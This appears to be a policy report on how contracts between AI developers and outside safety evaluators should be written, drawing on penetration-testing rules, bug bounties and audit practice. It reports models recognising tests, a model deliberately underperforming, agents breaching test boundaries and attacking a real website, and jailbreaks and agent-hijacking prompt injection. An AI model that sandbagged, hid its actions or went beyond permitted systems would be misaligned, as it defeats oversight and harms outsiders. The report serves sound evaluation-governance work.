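Pre-release tests were often short in 2025. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time can prevent false alarms as well as missed dangers, because evaluators can rerun tests that seem to show a problem. In 2026, UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and METR had ten with Claude Opus 5.5. The two evaluators had different questions, so the figures don't show that testing periods are getting longer.

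Apollo Research also tested Opus 4.6. It received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in an evaluation. Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. It said in a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card that its testing should not count as evidence "for or against" the model's alignment.

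UK AISI's results also give reason for caution, because they suggest a model may recognise a test even if it rarely mentions one. Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in only 2.3 per cent of its interactions with UK AISI, far less often than two earlier models, but when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80 per cent of the time.

Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 sets of tests for system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, and Apollo declined to give an assessment only for Opus 4.6. Apollo found strong evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could still report evidence that the model had deliberately underperformed. When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is hard to interpret, but bad behaviour can still be informative.

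*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this outcome should have caused alarm instead of being treated as a procedural detail. The criticism is partly fair, since Anthropic released the model even though a leading evaluator could not assess its alignment. But Anthropic published the outcome in words that Apollo endorsed, so readers could at least see that the model's alignment remained an open question.

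An agreement has to let the evaluator report that it reached no conclusion, because an evaluator that must deliver a verdict will be tempted to make weak evidence sound reassuring. It could truthfully write that it found no evidence of misalignment, and many readers would take that as good news. But a developer could also allow too little time for any evaluator to reach a conclusion, and still cite the evaluation in its system card. The evaluator should therefore explain what prevented a conclusion and what more it needed, much as auditors have duties when a client limits their work. The developer should then treat the question as unanswered when deciding whether to release the model.

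Withdrawal ends an evaluation before the evaluator has reported. An evaluator might withdraw if the developer refuses access the test needs, and it should be free to explain why. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings but still require disclosure of the engagement's purpose and dates. Readers would learn more than from a silent exit, but a developer could still read the findings and suppress the worst. A better rule would let the developer withdraw only before it receives the draft report.

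### Who hears about a serious finding?

Some findings need action before the final report. During METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic, Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some AI agents unmonitored. METR's public report did not describe a formal procedure for escalating the problem if Anthropic had refused to act. Evaluators may be able to rely on a developer's goodwill for a quick repair, but less so when a finding could delay a launch.

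Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator first report to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. That person would be accountable for the response, so a finding could not stay with the team whose work the evaluator criticised. But the senior employee may have reasons to play the finding down, or may lack the authority to act on it. Serious or unresolved concerns would therefore go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

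In exceptional cases, such as a potential legal violation or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. A government may be able to investigate or require a fix even if the developer disputes the finding. Developers are more likely to resist this step than any other, and Charnock and colleagues concede that it may be hard to establish while assessments remain voluntary.

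They leave open how serious a finding must be before it moves up a level. The parties are likely to disagree about seriousness just when they need the procedure, so deadlines would be easier to apply. For example, if the executive has not replied within two working days, the evaluator can go to the board without first proving how serious the problem is. For reports to government, the parties could list examples of reportable findings in advance, such as a model that still has access to another organisation's systems.

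These rights also need an exception in the NDA, or the evaluator could breach its contract by using them. Charnock and colleagues want individual evaluators protected from retaliation by the developer or their own employer if they report serious concerns to the authorities. This protection matters most when the agreement provides no route to government.

### A stopping clause for the invented engagement

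In place of an automatic end on release day, the evaluator might propose this:

> Testing will last ten working days, starting when all the access in this agreement works. The Evaluator will run 300 tasks and review every result, and may extend testing by up to five working days to investigate a suspected concealed action. The Developer may release the Model during an extension if it states publicly that testing is unfinished. Either party may halt the tests at once if the Model reaches a system outside the test environment. The Developer will then preserve the Model and its logs. Testing will resume when both parties agree that it is safe, and the Evaluator will get back the days it lost. The Evaluator may report that it could not reach a conclusion, but will explain why and what further work would help. Neither party will present this result as evidence that the Model is safe. Either party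 may withdraw by giving written reasons, but the Developer may not withdraw after receiving the draft report. The Evaluator will report any confirmed concealed action to the Developer's head of safety within one working day. If the head of safety does not answer in writing within two working days, or the Evaluator considers the answer inadequate, the Evaluator may take the finding to the board. If the Evaluator reasonably believes that people outside the company are in imminent danger, it may immediately inform the government body named in this agreement. No confidentiality term prevents these reports.

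Without the starting condition, a two-day delay in setting up accounts would use up a fifth of the testing period. The extension does not let the evaluator hold up the release, a power the developer would be unlikely to accept. The developer may still object to announcing that testing is unfinished, but it can make unfinished testing less likely by inviting the evaluator earlier.

The schedule leaves little time to respond to a late discovery. Suppose the evaluator confirms a concealed action on the last Friday of testing, a week before release. The head of safety hears by Monday and has until Wednesday to answer, which leaves the board two days before the release. If the evaluator confirms it during an extension, the board may not hear of it until after the release. The evaluator should therefore start with the tasks most likely to reveal concealment.

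## What do penetration-testing rules of engagement offer?

The emergency stop in the evaluator's proposal has a long history in computer security. In a penetration test, a client authorises specialists to attack its computers, buildings or staff as a criminal would, and to report the weaknesses they find. Breaking into a server or picking a lock is normally a crime without the owner's permission, so testers get that permission in writing before they start.

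The parties also write rules of engagement, which specify what the testers may attack, how and when, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) provide a template in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for the US standards agency NIST. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a US government template for buying penetration tests, still lists the 2008 guide. Experienced testers wrote a second guide, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES). Its *Pre-engagement Interactions* covers the discussions in which the client and the testers agree on the work.

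### From the targets to the emergency stop

The rules identify the targets precisely, for example by network address. Clients sometimes prefer to give only the company's name and let the testers find the targets, as a real attacker would. PTES advises against relying on this, because a machine that looks like the client's may belong to a hospital or a government agency. Testers should confirm who owns each target before they attack it. The number of targets is a poor measure of the work. PTES gives the example of a client that pays $100,000 for tests of a hundred addresses, then expects a test of one critical application for $1,000.

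The NIST template also calls for an "exclude list" of systems that the testers must leave alone. Some of these may belong to other companies, since a client can't give permission on behalf of its cloud provider. PTES requires the provider to agree to the test and name a security contact, because a weakness in a shared machine could expose the provider's other customers.

The section on methods sets out which attacks the testers may use and whether they may install or change files. PTES also has them ask whether, once they get in, they should stop, look for more weaknesses, or try to gain full control of the machine. If they plan to deceive staff, the client should approve the cover story in writing.

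Testers often work in the evening, when a failure would disrupt fewer people. PTES recommends adding 20 per cent to the estimated time to allow for interruptions, which would add two days to a ten-day AI evaluation. It also calls for a firm end date, with a new signed statement of work for any work after that. This protects testers from scope creep, where work grows beyond what the parties agreed.

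The contact list names the testers, the client's managers and the team that handles incidents. When testing a building's physical security, the testers also carry a signed form with telephone numbers, which they can show to police or guards.

Data-handling rules are strict because test results would help a real attacker. Scarfone and colleagues recommend encryption and isolated storage. They also want testers to log every step so the client can distinguish testing from a real attack.

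The template also requires criteria for halting the test, instructions for responding if the test damages the network or a real attack occurs, and a procedure for restarting. The test team's leader and the client's senior management both sign the document.

### The Dallas County arrests

A signed agreement protects testers only as far as the signatory's authority extends. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire Labs to test its computers and buildings. *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026) describes the terms. The rules of engagement named DeMercurio and Wynn as the testers, listed the Dallas County Courthouse among five possible sites, and allowed "physical attacks" such as lockpicking. Court officials did not want the local police to know in advance, but gave the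 testers a letter of authorisation to show to anyone who stopped them. The filing presents one side of a lawsuit, though it cites police video for most of its timeline.

Shortly after midnight on 11 September, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn found a courthouse door unlocked. They let it lock, opened it again with a makeshift tool, set off an alarm and waited for the police. A sergeant phoned one of the officials who had signed the letter, and the official confirmed that the work was legitimate. At 12:54 a deputy told the testers they could leave.

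The county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived two minutes later. He said the building belonged to the county, not the courts, and ordered his deputies to arrest both men. They spent about 20 hours in jail on accusations of burglary, and a magistrate raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known who had hired them.

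Everyone came to accept that the contract was real. The dispute was about whether the Judicial Branch could permit a break-in at a building it shared with the county. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that only he could authorise such work. Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm investigating for the courts found that they appeared to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw. It was unclear whether this authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, so the letter might not have covered the corridors.

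The investigators also found the contract ambiguous, particularly about tests after business hours. Krebs on Security's *Iowa prosecutors drop charges against men hired to test their security* (2020) reported that the contract prohibited forcing doors open. A contract that allows lockpicking but forbids forcing doors needs to specify whether testers may slip a tool past a latch. According to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*, the Judicial Branch said at the time that it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry.

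Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The testers sued the county and Leonard for false arrest, defamation and other wrongs. Goodin (2026) reports in *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* that the parties settled days before the trial. The testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), dates the agreement to 21 January 2026 in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. The county agreed to pay $600,000 in exchange for the testers dropping the case.

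The payment suggests that the county saw a serious risk of losing, but the settlement did not establish who could authorise the test. Slashdot's *After Six Years, Two Pentesters Arrested in Iowa Receive $600,000 Settlement* reported that the county attorney still thought the sheriff had acted correctly and would prosecute similar cases. The testers had gone to jail after their client's permission proved inadequate. According to Diaz, they could not hold that client, the Judicial Branch, to account in court because the legislature had given it immunity.

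In October 2019 the Iowa Supreme Court prohibited testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. It also required a lawyer to review every contract, and told administrators to consult sheriffs and other local officials. Consulting the sheriff alone would probably have prevented the arrests. The ban goes much further, and *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) objects that it rules out the only kind of test that had revealed critical weaknesses.

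### When an authority checks the scope

Secrecy was part of the problem in Iowa, since a test of how the police respond is worth less if the police expect it. European financial authorities address this with TIBER-EU, a framework for threat-led tests that the European Central Bank published in 2018. Testers study the attackers most likely to target a particular bank and imitate them against its live systems. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, not the staff who defend the systems. A test manager from the authority follows the work throughout.

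The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has, since January 2025, required financial firms that the authorities select to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years. The firm identifies which of its critical or important functions the test should cover, and the authority must validate that scope. If the scope includes an outside technology supplier, the firm must secure the supplier's participation. Afterwards, the authority receives a summary of the findings and the plans for fixing the problems, and attests that the test met the requirements.

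In an ordinary penetration test, a client can leave out its weakest system and then truthfully announce that it passed. In a DORA test, the bank drafts the scope, but an official who gains nothing from a good result must approve it. A bank that wanted to leave out its payment system would have to persuade that official. The official may still not notice what the draft omits, and most of the findings stay confidential.

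In the AI agreements of 2026, developers and evaluators settled the scope between themselves. A public body could validate the scope without running the tests itself, and would need far fewer specialists than if it evaluated every model. Its staff would still need to know enough to recognise gaps in the scope. Gaps are easier to recognise in banking, where supervisors know what a payment system does and why its failure would matter, than in AI, where experts disagree about which behaviours to look for.

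### What carries over to AI evaluation

Most of the clauses in a rules-of-engagement document have a counterpart in AI evaluation, although some need substantial changes.

| Clause | In a penetration test | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Listed networks, applications or buildings | The model versions under test, and every system the model may act on |
| Exclusions | A list of systems to leave alone | Everything the parties have not listed as permitted |
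| Methods | Permitted attacks and changes to files | Permitted prompts, tools and internet use, and which safeguards are off |
| Hours | Times when a failure does least harm | Times when someone is watching the model |
| Contacts | The client's managers and incident team | Both parties' security staff, and the owners of any real systems involved |
| Data handling | Passwords, network maps and weaknesses | Transcripts, test questions and anything the model collects |
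| Incident response and emergency stop | The testers stop and call the client | Someone cuts the model's network access and calls the other party |
| Written authorisation | A letter from the owner of the target | Permission from the developer and from the owner of any other system the model may use |

The exclusions change most when the tester is an AI agent instead of a person. A person can work from a short list of forbidden systems and use common sense about the rest. An agent with internet access could reach millions of systems, and nobody could list all those it should avoid, so the parties have to list what it may use and block everything else.

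Penetration-testing rules of engagement offer less help with publication. The client is normally the main reader of the report, so the NIST template covers what the testers must deliver but gives them no right to publish their findings. Some clients bar outside testers from the test data once the testers have submitted the final report. An AI evaluator in that position could not check its evidence if the developer later disputed a published finding.

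Such rules address a real security concern. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists access that outlasts its purpose among seven risks of outside evaluation. It recommends time-limited access and divides the safeguards between developers and evaluators. The parties could close the evaluator's accounts on the last day but keep an encrypted copy of the evidence for the evaluator to consult in a dispute.

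### When the model leaves the boundary

The comparison with penetration testing is weakest when the model under test acts on its own. A penetration tester controls the tool, so if a scanning program reaches the wrong network, someone probably gave it the wrong address or settings. An AI evaluator gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the steps, so the agent may cross a boundary that the evaluator intended to respect.

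The July 2026 incidents at UK AISI and Irregular, both in tests of hacking skills, show how this can happen. OpenAI reported that UK AISI had enabled internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. UK AISI had also switched off filters that restrict hacking. The agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. UK AISI considers this omission a possible cause of its incident.

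UK AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's models. The evaluation began on 25 July, and security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, so the emergency stop worked reasonably well. Earlier detection would have helped more than a faster stop. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity, which is a long time for a developer that may be running the same model elsewhere.

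Irregular had intended to keep its test off the internet and had told the models they had no access, but a configuration mistake connected them. In one test, the invented target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model attacked, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. Under PTES, human testers should check who owns a target, but a model that treats everything around it as simulated has little reason to, so the evaluator has to check before the test starts. The evaluator can also use domain names reserved for testing, such as those ending in ".test", which nobody can register.

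Both incidents suggest that written limits alone cannot contain an agent. The evaluator also needs network controls that work even if the agent misunderstands or ignores its instructions. These controls make the test less realistic, much as a list of approved addresses does in a penetration test. UK AISI could have supplied copies of common tools inside the test environment, but agents could not then have searched for others.

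The written limits still affect what the evaluator can conclude. UK AISI considered the OpenAI model's actions unsanctioned because they involved real outside services and the task did not require them. That judgement is sensible, but a developer could reply that nobody had told the model how to use the internet. If the instructions had clearly forbidden those services, the same actions would have been much stronger evidence that the model disregards limits. In the invented engagement, the evaluator is looking for unauthorised actions, so a vague boundary would leave the parties arguing about whether it had found any.

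### Who answers for harm to outsiders?

OpenAI reported that the affected third parties had received notice of the Irregular incident, but did not say who would be liable for any damage. PTES says that penetration testers must check the law wherever their targets are, because they will ultimately have to answer for breaking it, and that they should not assume their firm will take responsibility.

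That rule suits a person who chose the target but fits an AI evaluator less well, because the main offences of unauthorised access generally depend on what someone intended or knew. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to intentional access, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. A model cannot be prosecuted because it is not a legal person. An evaluator would be hard to convict if its agent accessed a real website without the evaluator's knowledge, but would have a much weaker defence if it noticed and let the agent continue.

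Outsiders are more likely to bring a civil claim for negligence, in which a court asks who failed to take reasonable care. A misconfigured test environment suggests that the evaluator was at fault. The developer might share the blame if it knew that the model had escaped from earlier tests and didn't warn the evaluator. It can also be hard to trace the harm to one company. In UK AISI's test, the OpenAI model used access to an outside service that another developer's agent had left exposed. The evaluator therefore needs logs of what each model did.

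A contract between the developer and the evaluator can settle which of them eventually pays for damage, though it can't remove an outsider's right to sue. Suppose an agent causes $5 million of damage and the evaluator's insurance covers $1 million. If the evaluator has to pay everything, a six-person evaluator will probably close, and the victims may never receive the rest. If the developer always pays, the evaluator has less reason to check its network controls. DORA requires testers to carry insurance that covers negligence and misconduct, and a similar requirement would suit AI evaluators if they could find affordable cover.

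For the invented engagement, the parties could divide the responsibility like this:

> The parties will list every system that the Model may use during the tests. All other systems are out of bounds. Whichever party supplies a listed system will confirm that it owns the system or has the owner's written permission. The Developer will tell the Evaluator about any earlier attempt by the Model to leave a test environment. The Evaluator will state the limits in the Model's instructions and enforce them with network controls, which both parties will check before testing begins. Someone able to cut off the Model's network access will be on duty whenever the Model is running. If the Model reaches a system that is out of bounds, the party that discovers this will tell the other within four hours, and the Evaluator will tell the system's owner within one day. The Developer will pay for harm to outsiders.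 If the Evaluator failed to maintain the agreed controls, it will contribute up to the limit of its insurance.

It is reasonable for the developer to pay for accidents in the test environment, even though it may object that it doesn't run that environment. It knows more than anyone else about how the model behaves, and it will soon release the same model to customers, whose networks may have weaker controls. The check before testing also lets the developer refuse to start if the environment looks unsafe.

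The evaluator still has to decide how to word the limits in the model's instructions. A long list of forbidden systems makes any violation clear, but few customers would write one, and it may alert the model that it is being tested. The evaluator could give half the tasks a full list and the other half a short, ordinary instruction such as "work only in this folder". If the model obeyed the list but ignored the short instruction, the full-list results would understate the risk to customers.

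## What do bug bounty terms offer evaluators who have no contract?

Suppose the talks in the invented engagement fail and the developer releases its model without an outside test. The evaluator can still test the model through an ordinary customer account, but the developer's terms of service may forbid the requests a safety test needs, such as attempts to get round the model's refusals. A bug bounty can lift some of those restrictions and pay the evaluator for what it finds.

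A bug bounty is a standing public offer to pay for reports of flaws. The company states which products and flaws are in or out of scope, what it pays, how to report a flaw and when the evaluator may publish it. Evaluators accept these terms by taking part, so there is no negotiation.

Bounties admit far more people than negotiated agreements do, but give them much less access. Almost anyone can join a public bounty, but participants see only what a customer sees. Private bounties fall in between. In one in May 2025, Anthropic let selected participants attack filters it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). It paid up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across many topics.

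A bounty open to anyone takes a lot of work to run, since someone has to read every report, and AI has made worthless reports easy to write. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). Google froze its bounty for open-source software amid similar complaints, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026).

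Bounties also produce one-sided evidence. An evaluator who runs 300 tasks without finding a problem has nothing to submit. If a company receives few reports, its product may be sound, or few capable people may have looked.

### Terms of service as a barrier

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It found that the terms for popular AI systems prohibited much of the research that had exposed weaknesses in released models. A developer could respond to such research by closing the evaluator's account or suing.

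Longpre and colleagues knew of four developers that had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator's output plagiarised existing work. Some evaluators avoided the most sensitive topics or shared their findings only with close contacts. These reports came from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, and left out anyone the terms had deterred altogether. They are good evidence that the problem existed, but not of how common it was.

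Several of the seven already had a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue evaluators who test in good faith and within stated rules. But these promises did not prevent suspensions, and they mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

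### What a safe harbour can promise

Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader legal safe harbour and a separate technical one to protect accounts from suspension. Under the legal safe harbour, the developer declares that good-faith research is authorised, waives any of its terms that would forbid it, and promises not to sue. Otherwise, US developers could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or a section of copyright law that prohibits bypassing technical locks. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

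The protection covers only evaluators who stay within the published rules, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They may also have to justify their actions afterwards, and merely claiming to do research does not protect a criminal.

Account suspension is probably a more common threat than a lawsuit, and harder to prevent, because evaluators and attackers send similar requests. Longpre and colleagues suggested that a university or non-profit could approve evaluators in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of their accounts. Alternatively, they suggested, the developer could run a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended wrongly. Advance approval is better for an evaluator with a deadline, since an appeal might take longer than the test. But a developer could still keep its critics out by working only with friendly institutions.

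A developer's promise does not bind prosecutors, and asking an image generator for certain illegal material may be a crime whatever the purpose. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. A developer also cannot authorise tests of other people's systems, much as the Iowa courts' letter failed to protect the testers they had hired.

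### Shared reports and a standard promise

One jailbreak can work on several companies' models, so an evaluator may need to warn all of them. In 2025, Longpre and others proposed a standard report form, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection, and better ways to pass reports to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. There was little evidence that developers published the reports or shared them with competitors.

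Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one set of answers into a report the evaluator can send to many developers, security agencies and databases. Only six fields are required. The tool accepts any kind of flaw, including behaviour that breaks a developer's own policies. It should save evaluators a lot of work, but it does not oblige a developer to act on a report, and it does not protect the person who sent it.

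HackerOne (2026) addressed the second problem in January by issuing a standard safe harbour for AI research, which companies that run programmes on its platform can adopt. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from terms of service that would interfere with it, and promises not to take legal action even if the evaluator bypasses technical protections. The definition of research includes looking for an "unintended outcome", so it can cover model behaviour as well as software faults. But the statement does not mention suspension. The exemption removes the usual grounds for closing an account, though an automated system might still lock the evaluator out.

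HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version, which does not widen a programme's scope. HackerOne also advises that a company should not be the only judge of whether research was in good faith.

Anthropic runs its public bounty on HackerOne but does not follow that advice. The company says it will generally presume good faith if evaluators follow its rules, but its May 2026 policy reserves "final and sole discretion" over good faith, the same wording that Longpre and colleagues criticised two years earlier. HackerOne's record of the policy has a blank entry for the AI safe harbour, so Anthropic had apparently not adopted it.

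### Three programmes compared

OpenAI has separate bounties for software security, AI safety and biological risk. In March, it opened its public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026), which pays up to $7,500 according to Quinn. In July, it turned a temporary bounty for biology jailbreaks into an ongoing private programme (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares the safety and biology bounties with Anthropic's public bounty.

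| Programme | What it pays for | What it excludes | Highest payment | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public bounty | Faults in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by the model | The policy gives no maximum | Anthropic must confirm in writing before publication |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company information, ways round account controls | Jailbreaks | $7,500 | The announcement gives no rule |
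| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology test | Other flaws | $50,000 | Participants sign an NDA |

Bounties for software faults can be much higher. OpenAI's security bounty now pays up to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

OpenAI's public safety programme accepts reports about a model's behaviour mainly when an agent does something harmful. For example, an attacker might plant text on a web page that makes a visitor's agent leak private data. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works 10 per cent of the time would still hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read the page.

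OpenAI also accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. A report that an agent deleted a customer's files and hid the deletion might qualify. A finding that a model conceals 1 per cent of its unauthorised actions would be harder to submit if no single case did much damage. For flaws outside its list, OpenAI looks for "discrete remediation steps", and the only remedy for such concealment might be to retrain the model.

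Companies have deliberately excluded most other behaviour. OpenAI left model safety issues out of its first bounty in 2023, explaining that they "are not individual, discrete bugs", as quoted by TechTarget. Google left jailbreaks and alignment issues out of the AI bounty it announced in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, Google told evaluators to report these problems anyway, but did not think a bounty was the right format for issues with a model's content.

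This is partly right, since a weakness in a model can survive retraining. But OpenAI's biology programme suggests that a company can pay for reports of behavioural flaws if it defines success precisely. Under the April terms of the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a participant had to find one prompt that made the model answer five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. A developer could set a similar challenge for concealed actions, perhaps with a fixed set of tasks and a definition of concealment.

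Exclusion from a bounty can also affect legal protection. Anthropic invites evaluators to email it about jailbreaks, but its safe harbour covers research that follows the bounty policy, whose scope excludes jailbreaks. An evaluator who accepts the invitation should therefore ask for written permission before testing.

### Does a bounty buy silence?

The main criticism of bounties is that a company can pay to learn about a flaw and then keep it from the public. The NDA in OpenAI's April terms covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. Participants could not disclose that they had defeated the safeguards, or that they had tried for a month and failed. The public would learn how well the safeguards had worked only if OpenAI chose to publish the results.

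A narrow scope can have a similar effect without an NDA. If a company pays far more for reports of software faults than for reports of harmful behaviour by an agent, skilled people have a reason to look for software faults. The company can then advertise a generous bounty while few people examine how its models behave.

Defenders of confidentiality point to coordinated disclosure, in which the evaluator reports a flaw privately and publishes after the company has had time to fix it. Longpre and colleagues give 90 days as the usual period. Some delay is clearly right for a prompt that gets a model to help with biological weapons.

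But this justifies only delaying publication, and some terms set no limit on how long. Under the rules Longpre and colleagues proposed, confidentiality expires after an agreed period, even if the company has done nothing. OpenAI's security team aimed to authorise publication within 90 days under its 2023 bounty, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), but evaluators had no right to publish if it missed that target. Anthropic's current policy supports evaluators' right to publish and promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but evaluators must wait for written confirmation, which has no deadline. OpenAI's summary of its April biology terms does not say when the NDA ends.

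Companies could also keep an attack secret while publishing the results of the bounty. For example, a company could report that 80 people had spent 2,000 hours on a challenge and that three had succeeded. Readers would learn a good deal about the safeguards from those figures, which would be of almost no use to an attacker.

Developers sometimes relax such terms. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives partners a model that finds software vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had dropped a rule against sharing findings outside the programme. Partners may now share them with regulators, other organisations and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards.

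An evaluator can also forgo the bounty and report flaws directly to the developer, as OpenAI generally prefers to do when it finds flaws in other organisations' software. An evaluator that does this with a released model avoids the bounty's NDA, but it may lose the bounty's safe harbour, and the terms of service still apply. In the invented case, the evaluator wants to publish a report on concealed actions, so a private bounty that forbids publication would be a poor substitute for the failed agreement, even if it paid well.

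### Terms worth borrowing

If the talks succeed, the evaluator can borrow several of these terms for its contract. One is a fixed publication date, a model that the evaluator's proposed 90-day limit on some redactions already follows. Another is the freedom to report similar flaws to other companies, which Anthropic's bounty policy allows and promises never to restrict. This freedom could matter a great deal to evaluators that test several developers' models, as METR does, because an ordinary NDA could stop them from warning a second developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models.

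A safe harbour is useful even to an evaluator with a contract, because the contract will end. The evaluator may later want to check whether the developer has fixed a flaw, and by then it will be an ordinary customer again. It could propose this:

> The Developer authorises the Evaluator's tests under this agreement, and good-faith tests of the released Model for 12 months afterwards. It waives any terms of service that would forbid these tests, and will not take legal action or suspend the Evaluator's accounts because of them. If it suspends an account by mistake, it will restore the account within one working day. If the parties disagree about whether the Evaluator acted in good faith, an independent person named in this agreement will decide. If a flaw may affect another company's model, the Evaluator may warn that company without revealing the Developer's confidential information.

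The developer may worry that an attacker could steal the evaluator's login and use the exempt account. It could reasonably limit the exemption to named staff and approved devices, and keep the right to pause an account briefly if it suspects theft.

An evaluator's contract should not include payment for each flaw found. A company can check most bounty reports by repeating the attack, but it cannot check an evaluator's overall judgment of risk that way. An evaluator that earned more for bad news would have a reason to exaggerate, so readers could reasonably doubt its findings.

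Bounties also would not reliably pay for a full evaluation. In April, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. If 50 equally skilled people each spent 40 hours on such a prize and one of them won, the average return would be $500, or $12.50 an hour. Some people will accept those odds for the challenge or the small chance of a large reward. But the six-person evaluator in the invented case would have to pay salaries for 480 hours of work over ten working days.

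## What does research on consultants and auditors show?

An evaluator that relies on clients for income must still be free to criticise them. Management consultants and financial auditors have faced this problem for much longer than AI evaluators. The consulting literature is mostly advice from experienced practitioners, while research on auditors includes controlled experiments, one of which changed who chose the auditors and who paid them.

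### How consultants and clients agree on the work

In *Flawless Consulting*, Block (2023) defines a consultant as someone who has influence over an organisation but no direct power to change it, which also describes an external evaluator well. Block calls the opening phase of a project "contracting". In this phase, the consultant and client explore the problem, share their expectations, and decide whether this consultant is right for the work. They repeat this conversation whenever something changes or a stage of the work ends.

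Consultants who talk about their disasters usually blame faulty contracting, according to Block. This is an observation from experience, and consultants whose projects failed may find the contract easier to blame than their work. Still, the contracting advice from Designed Learning, the training firm Block founded, takes little effort to follow. Its *Checklist #3* (2023) has consultants separate their essential wants from their desirable ones before the first meeting and decide in advance when it would be best not to proceed.

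The evaluator in the invented engagement might list choosing its own tasks, reading the model's full reasoning and publishing its conclusions as essential, and access to three earlier checkpoints as desirable. Without such a list, a tired negotiator could easily give up access to the reasoning to keep the checkpoints. The checklist also includes checking who is missing from the meeting. If the developer sends a lawyer and a partnerships manager, they may promise logs that only an absent engineer can provide.

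Block's advice differs most from the AI agreements of 2026 on renegotiation. METR and Redwood Research got six days at OpenAI instead of two because OpenAI kept inviting them back. Under Block's approach, the parties would have expected to revisit the terms once the investigators found that most of the transcripts were missing. A dated record of each change would also help outsiders judge disputes like the one between Apollo Research and OpenAI over whether the assessment had narrowed.

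Contracting can succeed without producing a project. In *Some Nuances of Contracting*, a chapter of the same book, Block says the goal includes agreeing on what work the two sides will not do. An evaluator that turns down a hopeless brief has therefore not wasted its time, though its funders may need convincing.

### When the client names the wrong problem

Block credits the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein with identifying three roles for consultants: expert, pair of hands, and collaborator. A consultant who acts as a pair of hands accepts the manager's diagnosis and methods and carries out the plan. If the diagnosis is wrong, the plan fails and the consultant is easy to blame. An evaluator that agrees only to rerun the developer's refusal tests takes the same risk.

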